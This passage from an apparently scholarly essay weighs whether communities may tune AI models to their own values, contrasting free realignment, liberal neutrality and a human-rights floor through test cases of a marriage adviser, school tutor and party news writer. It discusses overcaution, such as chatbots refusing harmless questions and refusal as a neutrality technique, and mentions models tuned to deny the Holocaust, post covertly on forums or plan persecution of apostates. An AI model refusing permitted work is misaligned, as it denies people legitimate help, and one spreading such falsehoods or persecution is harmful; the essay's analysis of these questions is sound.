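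This argument gives rights to owners rather than communities, which is a larger difference than Hartford's list of deserving groups suggests. A church that owns the server can decide what advice its marriage adviser gives. But if the woman who consults it owns a laptop, the same reasoning allows her to run a model that advises her to take the job, whatever her elders think. The argument therefore benefits a dissenter who has her own computer, but not a pupil whose tablet belongs to the school.

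Ownership also does little to settle what someone may do to the public. A car's owner, for example, may not drive it along the pavement. Hartford accepts that it is good for popular chatbots on the open web to resist dangerous and controversial questions, so he mainly defends private copies. Defending Gab's account on X requires another argument.

### Distrust of a few moral legislators

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations, and conclude that all alignment is censorship. Aligning a model makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Someone has to choose which, and they argue that this choice is political even when the company calls it safety. Companies make such choices when they filter training data, train the model further, and add system prompts and filters.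 For example, before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI's system prompt told ChatGPT to refuse general questions about how to vote.

States can influence these choices too. Wang and Göksel point to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, and fear that an American government could make chatbots equally unhelpful about abortion. They also think companies have a legal reason to refuse too much. American law largely protects social networks from liability for what users post, but AI companies claim that their models create content, so the companies may be liable for it. Instagram carries diagrams on how to pick a lock, but they report that ChatGPT refuses to explain it.

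Their definition is very broad, and they concede that censorship isn't always objectionable. Their remedies are transparency, appeals, research into circumvention and truly open models, which fall short of a right for every community to train its own model. Others expected communities to do so anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2022 that there would be as many approaches to model bias as there are ideologies, and that the result would be "extraordinarily messy". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog.

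McCluskey describes a tidier version, in which each community has its own AI, much like its own library, and a bias in one hardly matters elsewhere. He doubted this would happen, because economies of scale favour a few global systems. It looks more feasible than when he wrote, now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. He also worried that a company that builds one society's beliefs into its model gives other societies a reason to race it. Local models might at least reduce that pressure.

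A member of a strict community could use the same argument against its elders. They too are a few people legislating for many when they choose the marriage adviser's training examples. They may not count as censors under Wang and Göksel's definition, since they are neither a state nor, usually, a corporation, but they use the same technique when they make the answer "take the job" less probable. Being able to ask a different model protects the member from bad legislators, whether in California or in her own church. Distrust of moral monopolies therefore supports a community's right to tune a model only if its members may also consult models tuned by others.

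### Disagreement that does not go away

If ideally informed and patient people would all end up agreeing about ethics, developers could in principle aim every model at what those people would agree on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call the assumption of such agreement the Axiom of Rational Convergence and decline to make it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction to get a geometry that suits a different surface. They also think the evidence is against convergence, since some disagreements survive education, information and plenty of time to think. They argue that societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures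 and habits of compromise act like the stitches in a quilt of different patches.

Without a single target, they ask whether a model behaves appropriately in its setting. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), sets out the theory behind this approach. Between strangers, norms determine what is appropriate. A norm is behaviour that a group encourages through its conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Norms can be quite arbitrary, and they vary with place, role and culture. A swear word may suit an assistant for comedy writers but would be out of place in one for a kindergarten. A model meant to be acceptable in every setting ends up sounding bland, like a corporate helpline.

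Proponents of this view would have a developer supply a base model with fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities would copy the model and adapt the rest of its behavior through prompts, fine-tuning or feedback from members. Apps for comedy writers in a religiously conservative country and in a secular one could start from the same base model.

This is close to free realignment, but some limits remain. The base model's developer is still responsible for its safeguards, and the later paper requires communities to respect "broader societal constraints", which it leaves largely unspecified. The paper acknowledges that this is the hard part. One of its examples is an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, much as Gab reportedly did. It asks whether the base model's developer should try to stop the network, or whether that would be an inappropriate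 act by a powerful company, and says there is no single answer. According to the paper, a society can easily tolerate one odd person with an odd assistant, but the "hard problem of toleration" is getting large groups to put up with smaller ones that they find unacceptable.

Even if Leibo and colleagues are right that moral disagreement is permanent, it isn't obvious why the community should decide. Husbands disagree with wives, and church members with their pastor, so someone who takes disagreement as basic has no clear reason to defer to the church as a whole rather than to each member. Nor is a norm good just because a community accepts it, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge when they mention that people once considered slavery appropriate.

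Leibo and colleagues also extend the theory to facts, which seems a mistake. They hold that what a group counts as a fact depends on its norms about evidence, and that these norms are as culturally contingent as any others, though they treat disputes that better information might resolve as a separate category. If so, a rule that models must be accurate would be another local custom, and it would be harder to say what is wrong with Arya's instructions on the Holocaust. Communities do have different standards of evidence, but the number of people murdered doesn't depend on those standards, so the case for local norms is stronger without this claim.

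### A model that plans persecution

A movement could tune a model to identify a town's apostates from their public posts, write a sermon naming them and plan a campaign to drive them out. Its members could be sincere, own their computers, distrust Silicon Valley and disagree deeply with everyone else about apostasy. If the four arguments justify allowing the marriage adviser, they appear to justify allowing this model too, in which case they justify too much.

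Kukathas is especially open to criticism here, since he holds that people are bound by their conscience even when it is mistaken, and that others should not violate it. A reviewer in Mises Review, who otherwise admires the book, objects that someone who follows a mistaken conscience may still do wrong, as Thomas Aquinas taught. In *Two constructions of libertarianism*, Kukathas (2009) compares a "Union of Liberty", where one standard of liberty applies to everyone, with a "Federation of Liberty", where communities live by their own standards. He admits that the federation could in theory contain no community that values liberty, and that even slavery might be lawful in it. He still finds the federation arguably preferable, because the union could end up under a strong authority with little respect for dissenting moral traditions.

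Defenders have a better reply when the victims are outsiders. The apostates have already left the movement, so it has no claim to govern them. Nozick's framework rules out force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that in his later work he would let a society make one layer of ethics compulsory. That layer consists of negative rights, which require others to leave a person alone, for instance by not attacking or robbing her. Driving a family out of its home violates these rights, whether a person or a model drew up the plan.

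That is a reason to condemn the persecution, but it doesn't settle what to do about the model. The usual answer is to punish the act and leave the model alone. Hartford tells his readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife. McCluskey remarks that nobody expects telephones to refuse to help Al Qaeda recruit. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's point that people normally blame a harm on whoever could have avoided it most easily. For example, a burglar can refrain from burglary more easily than his phone company can prevent it.

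If blame falls on whoever could easily have prevented a harm, the builders of a model designed to find apostates are to blame for the harm it does, just as a zoo is to blame if it fails to lock the lion's cage. They could have prevented the harm by not building the model. Punishing the misuse rather than the toolmaker is sensible for a general tool such as a telephone, but it also requires an authority that wants to punish the misuse. In the 67 countries that criminalise gay sex, a model used to find gay men might belong to the police.

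### Outputs that leave the group

On Kukathas's islands, a rule against women's careers binds only the islanders. A model is harder to confine to one community. Strangers copied GPT-4chan before its host cut off access, and Gab AI replied in public threads on X to people who had never joined Gab. A group's right to govern its members doesn't extend to these outsiders, who never agreed to its rules and can't leave a group they don't belong to.

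Defenders can answer that groups have always affected outsiders. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmentalists who lobby for rules that bind everyone, and indigenous communities that try to make developers respect traditional land tenure. They regard these as legitimate ways for groups to assert their norms and leave the resulting conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a blog post sympathetic to Nozick, also concedes that real communities interfere with each other and need some way to settle disputes.

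So someone can consistently want an outside authority to settle disputes between communities but not to inspect what happens inside them. But then communities can't tune a model as they like if it addresses the public. The authority also needs somebody to complain. The couple at the bakery know who turned them away and why, whereas the users of /pol/ argued for days about who or what was posting in their threads.

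Elders who enforce an association's rules can see whom they hurt, and sometimes they relent, which is one way communities change. But a fine-tuned model keeps giving the old advice until someone retrains it. Leibo and colleagues want models that keep learning from the approval and disapproval of the people around them, which would help as long as the dissenters' disapproval counted.

### The adviser, the tutor and the news writer

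The marriage adviser is the easiest case for free realignment. It addresses only the community's own members, and Kukathas would say that the woman with the job offer keeps her liberty even if she would lose a great deal by leaving. Her husband may ask the adviser how to persuade her and use its advice. If he locks her in, the law should punish him but leave the adviser online.

The view also allows the school tutor, because the parents chose the school and the network owns the tablets. The thirteen-year-old had no say in either and has no other tutor to ask. Kukathas would still not let the state step in to make pupils more autonomous. Norton agrees with him that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal associations, but insists that everyone must get an education and that the state may protect children whose parents fail to meet minimal standards of care. A tutor that teaches fractions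 and the water cycle well probably meets the education requirement. Norton's example of failed care is the refusal of medical treatment, and it isn't clear that he would also count a lesson against homosexuality.

Freedom of association does very little to justify the news writer, because most of its readers don't belong to the party. Ownership entitles the party to run the software, and distrust of a few big companies is a reason to welcome more publishers. A defender would therefore let the party publish, hold it liable for any libel and invite its opponents to build their own news writer. This is reasonable where the opponents have the money to do so and readers can tell the two news writers apart. In a town where the party's several hundred stories a day are most of the local news, Norton's question about who holds power would probably count against the party.

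## The view that liberal neutrality sets the limit

Liberal neutrality is the principle that public power should not favour one view of the good life over another. It bars a government from pushing its citizens towards piety or away from it, but it doesn't bar a church from doing so. Applied to AI, the principle puts little limit on community models and a fairly strict one on any model that acts for the state. It is harder to apply to an assistant that nearly everybody uses and no government owns. Defenders of free realignment treat a global company much like a village church, since they hold that each may tune whatever it owns.

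### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Philosophers mean several things by neutrality. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes them by whether they concern the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself or its effects. A state breaks neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy to make some way of life more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of justification if its basic reason for the policy is a judgment about how good a way of life is. It breaks neutrality of effect if the policy helps one way of life more than its rivals and nothing else the state does makes up the difference.

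Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose assistant, "My husband doesn't want me to take a job in the next town. What should I do?" The assistant asks about the pay, the commute and what each of them wants, and treats the decision as hers. Its developer doesn't want to change anybody's marriage, and chose this approach because users disagree about how to live. The answer is therefore neutral in aim and justification. But it is not neutral in effect, because if a million wives receive it, some who would have deferred to their husbands will take jobs instead. Now suppose a government has the assistant encourage wives to defer, because officials expect this to reduce divorce and so save money on housing. The justification is neutral, since it doesn't assume that traditional marriage is better, but the aim is not, since the officials intend to promote traditional marriage.

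Patten thinks neutrality of effect would rule out almost every policy, because even basic liberties make unpopular ways of life less likely to survive than if people couldn't leave them. He thinks neutrality of intention permits too much, because legislators could establish an official church if their only aim were to make the state look more legitimate. He prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to be equally accommodating to different ways of life. A council that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game. An assistant would be neutral in this way if it gave equally good help to a wife who wants to please her husband and a wife who wants a job.

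Patten thinks the state should be neutral so that people have a fair opportunity to live by the values they hold. In his view, other considerations can outweigh this reason, and the state has no reason at all to be neutral towards values hostile to other people's self-determination. Patten argues that people who demand neutral treatment for such values contradict themselves, because they claim an opportunity that they want the state to deny to others.

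### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of these ideas in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and restated it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He starts from what he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that people living under free institutions normally arrive at conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable. They therefore need some other basis for settling fundamental political questions.

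Rawls calls a doctrine reasonable if it accepts constitutional democracy and its laws. Reasonable citizens propose terms of cooperation that they think others could accept as free and equal people, without being dominated or manipulated. Rawls calls this the criterion of reciprocity. Giving reasons that others can understand is not enough to meet it. Rawls notes that the sixteenth-century theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him. Denying some people religious liberty, or denying women the vote, violates the criterion.

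So a doctrine can be both patriarchal and reasonable. A church that teaches wives to obey their husbands counts as reasonable if it accepts wives' equal legal rights and no longer hopes to change those rights. A movement that wants the state to punish apostates is unreasonable however many people support it, though that support might be enough for it to pass Sorensen and colleagues' looser test.

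Public reason is Rawls's name for arguing about fundamental political questions with reasons that all citizens might accept. He asks it of judges, officials and candidates for office. He says it does not apply to churches, clubs and the rest of what he calls the background culture, "nor to media of any kind." He draws this line because citizens together hold ultimate power over one another within the basic structure, a society's main political and social institutions, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. A club has no such power over its members. Even for officials, Rawls makes public reason a moral duty rather than a legal one, because a legal duty would conflict with free speech.

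He also treats secular moral philosophies like religions. He distinguishes political autonomy, including legal independence and an equal share in political power, from the moral ideal of critically examining one's deepest aims. He counts only the first as a political value, since many religious citizens reject the second. If a state's chatbot told the woman to take the job because everyone should live on their own terms, it would be promoting a doctrine, much as the marriage adviser does. It could still tell her that the law allows her to take the job.

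### Decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, an essay he later expanded into a book, Rawls (1993) argues that liberal peoples should respect some non-liberal peoples, which he calls decent, as members in good standing of international society. A decent people may have an official religion and deny women full political equality, but it must respect a limited set of human rights, consult its members on important decisions and deal justly with other peoples. His main example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. The philosopher Catherine Audard quotes him as saying that how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members are "two different things". She reports that some critics think his conditions excuse too many restrictions on human rights, while cultural relativists such as John Gray think he still judges the whole world by a liberal standard.

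The idea applies naturally to a national assistant. If Kazanistan built one that taught its official religion, Rawls would presumably want other countries to respect that. It applies less well to a church inside a democracy, because the church's members are also citizens, and the woman with the job offer has the same rights as anyone else.

It is still worth asking a church to consult its members. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish procedural pluralism, which concerns how people develop a model, from behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values it expresses. If wives as well as elders wrote the marriage adviser's training examples, the process would be pluralistic even if they agreed on a single answer. Conversely, an AI company can let a few employees design an assistant that lists everybody's views.

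### Whether a dominant assistant is part of the basic structure

Patten says that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. It doesn't obviously apply to a church's model either. It does apply to a state's own chatbot, such as the one on America.gov, and the US government has begun to ask for neutrality in the models it buys. It's harder to say whether it applies to ChatGPT. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) extends the principle of neutrality to private AI developers but gives little argument for doing so. One could argue that an assistant used by nearly everyone has become part of society's basic structure.

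This argument has some merit. Rawls includes the family in the basic structure because it raises children and passes a society's culture to the next generation. An assistant that helped most children with their homework and explained the news to most adults would do some of both. If schools, employers and benefits offices all relied on it, people would find it very hard to avoid.

But at present a user can change assistants in a minute or run an open-weight model instead, and an assistant can't fine or imprison anyone. Even if it were part of the basic structure, it wouldn't have to give neutral answers. The family is part of that structure, and Rawls doesn't require parents to use public reason at home. The law should then keep the assistant compatible with equal citizenship, for instance by stopping it from giving women worse help than men.

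So the claim is weak for today's commercial assistants and stronger for a system that people have no choice but to use. A more modest argument applies to assistants that people can choose not to use. A company that offers an assistant to everybody without declaring an allegiance invites people to rely on it as impartial, and misleads them if it isn't. A church doesn't mislead people in this way if it says whose teaching its model follows.

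Perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of life, don't accept that respect requires neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that some neutralists think the state respects people by respecting the doctrines that they have reasonably reached and that form part of their identity. Perfectionists can reply that the state respects people by respecting their ability to reason, which is compatible with telling them they are wrong and why. On that view, an assistant could respectfully argue that the woman should take the job. This reply is persuasive for a conversation between friends, but less so when one company decides which argument hundreds of millions of people will hear.

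### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be politically neutral. Neutrality itself expresses values such as tolerance, the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and staying silent tends to favour the stronger side. Biases in the training data and in the people who rate answers are technical obstacles. But they think developers can approximate neutrality, and describe eight ways to do so. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems in use.

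| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the question | Users get no help, perhaps even about their rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | A label says that the answer is biased | The answer can still do harm |
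| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers can't fit the individual |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | Users see less of opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know them may still be influenced |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently biased systems coexist | Users may be confused, and unsafe systems can spread |

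Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none succeeds on every criterion. The five techniques they say give users agency are the same five they mark down on safety. By these ratings, a developer has to choose between safety and user agency.

Neutrality through diversity is the form of neutrality most favourable to community models. Fisher and colleagues believe that most assistants lean liberal. If so, a conservative church's AI adviser makes the range of assistants more balanced, even though its own answers are one-sided. Fisher and colleagues add that this works only if people know each system's leanings, and they suggest a "political nutrition label" to disclose them.

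They also tested several models, all now old. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both-sides answers to 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted direct ones. Their idea of neutrality therefore stops at those rights, which they treat as settled. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found 75% agreement.

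An answer can also look balanced because it presents several views, yet leave out much of what people think. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, assessed how well eight models covered the range of opinion on 60 questions, with the help of 1,209 participants in a study designed to represent the US population. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of a maximum of 1.

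### Whether alignment training leans left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers shouldn't try to remove the liberal lean of models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are progressive concerns, and honesty means following expert consensus on subjects such as climate change, which the far right rejects more often. The training guidelines don't mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a defect are arguing against alignment.

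The point about honesty is sound but doesn't count against neutrality, which concerns views of the good life and doesn't require anyone to misreport facts about the climate. The point about harmlessness is weaker. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, and a conservative might include the break-up of a family. If loyalty and authority are missing from the guidelines, developers left them out and could add them, so the result Hagendorff describes is likely under current practice but not inevitable.

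Hagendorff also admits that many studies of political bias have poor methods, but he thinks the lean must exist because so many of them find it. Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that many of these studies make a model agree or disagree with political statements, so it can't say that there are arguments on both sides. The lean they find may come partly from this format, but it can't all come from it, because Hagendorff also cites studies of how models summarise news and rate news outlets.

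Tam studied what happens inside a model when training makes its answers balanced. She compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one from before and one from after it was trained to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, she had found a direction in the later version's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scores along this direction correctly identify the Republican tweet in a pair with one from each party about 93.5% of the time. She then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored their internal activity along that direction.

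The first version's scores ran from -0.5 to 1.253, and it often completed political sentences like an activist for one side or the other. The second version's scores ran from -0.011 to 0.388, and it listed arguments from several sides. Tam also identified five internal features linked to partisan policy talk. Some were active in the first version on some of the 84 prompts, but none was active in the second version on any of them. When she strengthened such features on 12 prompts, the first version took sides on political subjects, while the second stayed balanced.

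The trained version still had the partisan structure, however. In earlier work, Tam had pushed it along the whole partisan direction and obtained partisan text. She therefore calls its neutrality functional rather than structural, meaning that only its output is neutral. Her evidence comes from one small model. As she acknowledges, she derived the direction from the trained version, so the first version's scores don't reliably measure partisanship. The comparison also can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of learning to follow instructions.

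Structural neutrality would be an odd goal anyway, since a model has to represent what Republicans and Democrats say to describe either fairly. But the finding does help explain why Rozado could build RightWingGPT so cheaply. Such training probably brings out views that the model can already express, which is much easier than teaching them from scratch.

### "Many things go"

The philosopher Rebecca Lowe argues, in an essay for the Cosmos Institute, that liberals believe "many things go", not that "anything goes". There can be many ways to live a good life, but a life spent enslaving people is not one of them. Lowe calls this bounded pluralism, and she takes the bounds from liberalism's own commitments to freedom and to people's basic moral equality. She thinks critics misunderstand liberal pluralism when they charge, as they have long done, that a doctrine which accommodates everyone must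 accommodate its enemies.

Lowe's essay is about liberalism, not AI models, but one of its arguments bears on Altman's weighted average. She rejects "meeting in the middle" because it gives a view weight just for being expressed. If one person in the room defends slavery, the middle moves towards slavery. An assistant that averaged its users' opinions would have the same fault, and one that listed them all might too.

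Someone who doesn't already value freedom will not find the bounds compelling. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* suggests that liberals might accept this and admit that their neutrality is superficial compared with the values beneath it. Patten similarly defends neutrality for openly liberal reasons.

Lowe's bounds also don't by themselves settle whether a community model should be banned. They specify which views a liberal should reject, but Lowe insists that the law must leave people free to support illiberal things and even to do some of them. She leaves individuals to judge when to intervene, and recommends arguing back. A liberal can therefore think the marriage adviser is wrong without having grounds to ban it.

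### Neutrality and the three cases

Neutrality doesn't bind the marriage adviser, because it has no public power. Its church holds a reasonable doctrine in Rawls's sense if the church accepts the woman's equal rights as a citizen. Rawls thinks the government has no interest in how husbands and wives relate as such, though it may act where women's equality is at stake. Patten might allow the state to do more. If he counted wifely obedience as hostile to women's self-determination, then on his view the state wouldn't owe the adviser equal treatment and could, for example, deny it a grant it gives other counselling services. A benefits office that adopted the adviser would clearly break neutrality.

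The school tutor may teach that homosexuality is a grave wrong if the schools are private. Rawls thinks that all citizens in a democracy need to learn the basics of constitutional government, so the state could require the tutor to also teach that gay people have the same civil rights as everyone else. A state school could use the tutor only if it no longer taught that homosexuality is wrong.

Rawls's view gives little reason to object to the news writer. He expects candidates and their campaign managers to respect public reason, but that is a moral duty about the kind of reasons they give. A party that argues from equal rights or public safety can satisfy it without quoting an opponent. Once the party's statements become news stories, they count as media, which Rawls exempts altogether. That changes if the party wins office and pays for the news writer with public money, because the state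 would then be taking sides.

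## The view that human rights are a floor

Some writers on AI treat models much as Rawls treated decent peoples. They would let communities adapt a model to local values as long as it stays above a floor of human rights. Unlike free realignment, this view sets a limit that the community can't remove. The limit applies to a church's model as well as a government's, which isn't true of liberal neutrality.

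### Agreement without a shared reason

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, makes the best-known argument for this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thinks AI developers need principles that people with very different beliefs could accept as fair, and don't need to find the true moral theory. To find these principles, developers could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combine everyone's preferences by something like a vote. They could also look for principles that different moral traditions already share, and Gabriel sees human rights as a promising candidate.

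Rawls called agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus, in which people can agree for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because God made people in his image, and an atheist because of what torture does to its victims. They disagree about God, but they can agree that a model shouldn't help a torturer.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) builds on Gabriel's argument and proposes human rights as a baseline that particular communities can add to. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) relies on the observation that nations arrive at largely the same basic protections whether they start from religious, ethical or political premises, and it makes no moral case for human rights. People's values in general vary much more, even within one country, so they make a poorer basis for an international agreement on AI.

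This consensus is weaker than it looks, because a treaty shows only what a government was willing to sign. Rawls wanted citizens to find support for the shared principles in their own beliefs. Egypt and Pakistan have both ratified the main treaty on freedom of religion, yet about 64% of Muslims in each country favoured death for people who leave Islam, according to the estimate based on Pew's survey. A defender could reply that only reasonable doctrines belong in the consensus, so the number of people who hold other doctrines doesn't matter. But then someone has to decide which doctrines are reasonable, and the floor no longer rests on agreement.

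Governments also agree least about the rights that matter most for community models. Nearly all governments condemn slavery and torture, at least in public. They agree much less about equality within marriage or the rights of gay people, and illiberal communities want their own models on these subjects. A floor made only of negative rights would be easier to agree on, but the marriage adviser, the school tutor and the news writer would probably all meet it.

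### Which rights, and whom they bind

Most of the relevant rights come from a few international documents. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 turned much of it into treaty law. The covenant guarantees equality before the law and forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, religion and political opinion. It also protects freedom of religion and freedom of expression. Freedom of expression covers much one-sided and offensive speech, though states must prohibit incitement to hatred.

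CEDAW, the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, reaches further into private life. It gives a wife the same right as her husband to choose a profession and an occupation. It also obliges states to try to change customs based on stereotyped roles for men and women.

None of these treaties mentions sexual orientation. But in 1994 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, found that Tasmania's law against gay sex violated the right to privacy. It also read the covenant's references to sex discrimination as including sexual orientation, a reading that many governments reject.

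Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, signed CEDAW in 1980 but has never ratified it. For companies, the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They have no legal force of their own. They call on companies to avoid infringing people's rights, check the effects of their business, and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through business relationships. If national law conflicts with human rights, a company should look for ways to honour the rights as far as it can.

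Human rights law applies to a church indirectly, through the laws that a state passes, because a church is not a state and usually not a business. CEDAW requires states to act against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise". But anyone who claims that a church's chatbot violates a woman's rights still has to explain who had a duty to her and what that duty was. They might argue that the state failed to protect her, or that the company that published the model's weights ignored a foreseeable use. The second claim would be hard to prove against a company that had never heard of the church, although the company could have considered such uses before release and restricted them in its licence.

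### The marriage adviser and two conflicting rights

The marriage adviser tells a woman to turn down a job because her husband objects. CEDAW gives her the same right as her husband to choose an occupation. But the covenant protects the church's freedom to teach its religion and the woman's freedom to follow that teaching. The adviser's supporters and critics can therefore both appeal to human rights.

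Under the covenant, a state may restrict religious practice by law where this is necessary to protect, among other things, the fundamental rights of others. The Human Rights Committee added in 2000 that freedom of religion may not be used to justify discrimination against women. This seems to favour the woman, but it doesn't settle whether advice she is free to ignore counts as discrimination.

On a narrow reading, a model overrides a right only if it helps someone take it away. The adviser passes if it tells her that the law lets her accept the job but her church asks her not to. People often decline to use their rights for religious reasons, as a monk does when he gives away his property. The adviser could also help her husband write her a heartfelt plea to stay at home. It would fail if it told her falsely that she needed his legal permission, or told him how to intercept letters from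 the employer.

On a broad reading, a model that teaches wives to obey already violates equality, because it gives women less say on account of their sex. CEDAW's requirement that states change stereotyped customs gives this reading some support. But if applied consistently, the reading would also cover the same teaching in a sermon, and probably Magisterium AI's accurate explanation that the Catholic Church doesn't ordain women. A state can counter stereotypes in less drastic ways, such as teaching against them in its schools and funding other counselling services.

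The narrow reading is more plausible, but it depends on a judgment about when pressure becomes coercion, which the list of rights doesn't define. If the woman would lose her home and children by disobeying, it matters little that the adviser only gave advice. A human-rights floor therefore rules out the worst versions of the adviser but doesn't settle whether the ordinary version is acceptable.

### How developers write their own floors

 

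Some developers have written comparable limits into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) introduces its red-line principles by stating that "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission." It bars anyone from using OpenAI's models, in any deployment, to facilitate severe harms such as genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance, or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the red lines.

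OpenAI doesn't let developers who build on its models switch off the ban on content that demeans people for their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. In one example, the assistant agrees to write an advertisement for a flatmate but leaves out the user's condition that no white people apply. On most moral questions, the assistant should by default give context without taking a side, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Another example concerns the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI wants the assistant to explain why communities value jirgas and to mention that some of their rulings have been criticized on human-rights grounds. An answer that recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts counts as a violation.

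A church could build much of the marriage adviser on these terms, since developers may give a model a point of view, such as opposition to affirmative action. But another rule, which developers can't override, requires the assistant to help users reach their own decisions rather than decide for them. When a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, the recommended answer is that only she can decide. Taken literally, this rule would stop the adviser from telling the woman to refuse the job, and a feminist adviser from telling her to take it.

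OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company has few fixed rules. If its models followed only the instructions that OpenAI thought were good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Truthfulness and objectivity are therefore defaults that explicit instructions can override.

OpenAI is stricter about its own consumer products. Its policy *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

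The *Model Spec* limits localization but makes an exception for legal compliance. This is a serious gap in a human-rights floor, because the state often violates these rights itself. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where the model might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request breaks the law. That response is more honest than silence, but it does little to help a gay teenager who has a question.

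Albergotti's article, published by Semafor on the same day as the policy, also describes a harder test. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The global version would remain available there. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so a version for officials may fall outside it, although the red lines still apply. When OpenAI (2025) launched its national partnerships programme, it promised to spread "democratic AI", and its principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The article describes what the UAE hoped for from an unfinished product, so it doesn't show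 that OpenAI broke any of these commitments.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks its Claude models to be a presence that people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of making the world less diverse, though it doesn't have to please everyone or avoid taking positions. The absolute prohibitions mostly concern catastrophes, such as mass-casualty weapons and illegitimate seizures of power, while equal treatment and religious freedom are among the many values Claude has to weigh. A business that builds on Claude can't stop it from telling users what it won't help with, so a woman using a church's adviser could at least learn that she needs to ask elsewhere.

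### A floor of accuracy and honesty

Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that doesn't mention human rights. They want a model to aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but not to breach accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result. It may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a satisfied customer. If it can't help within these limits, it can always refuse. OpenAI's arrangement is almost the reverse, because a developer may tell a model to feign ignorance about what it is based on but may not have it demean a minority.

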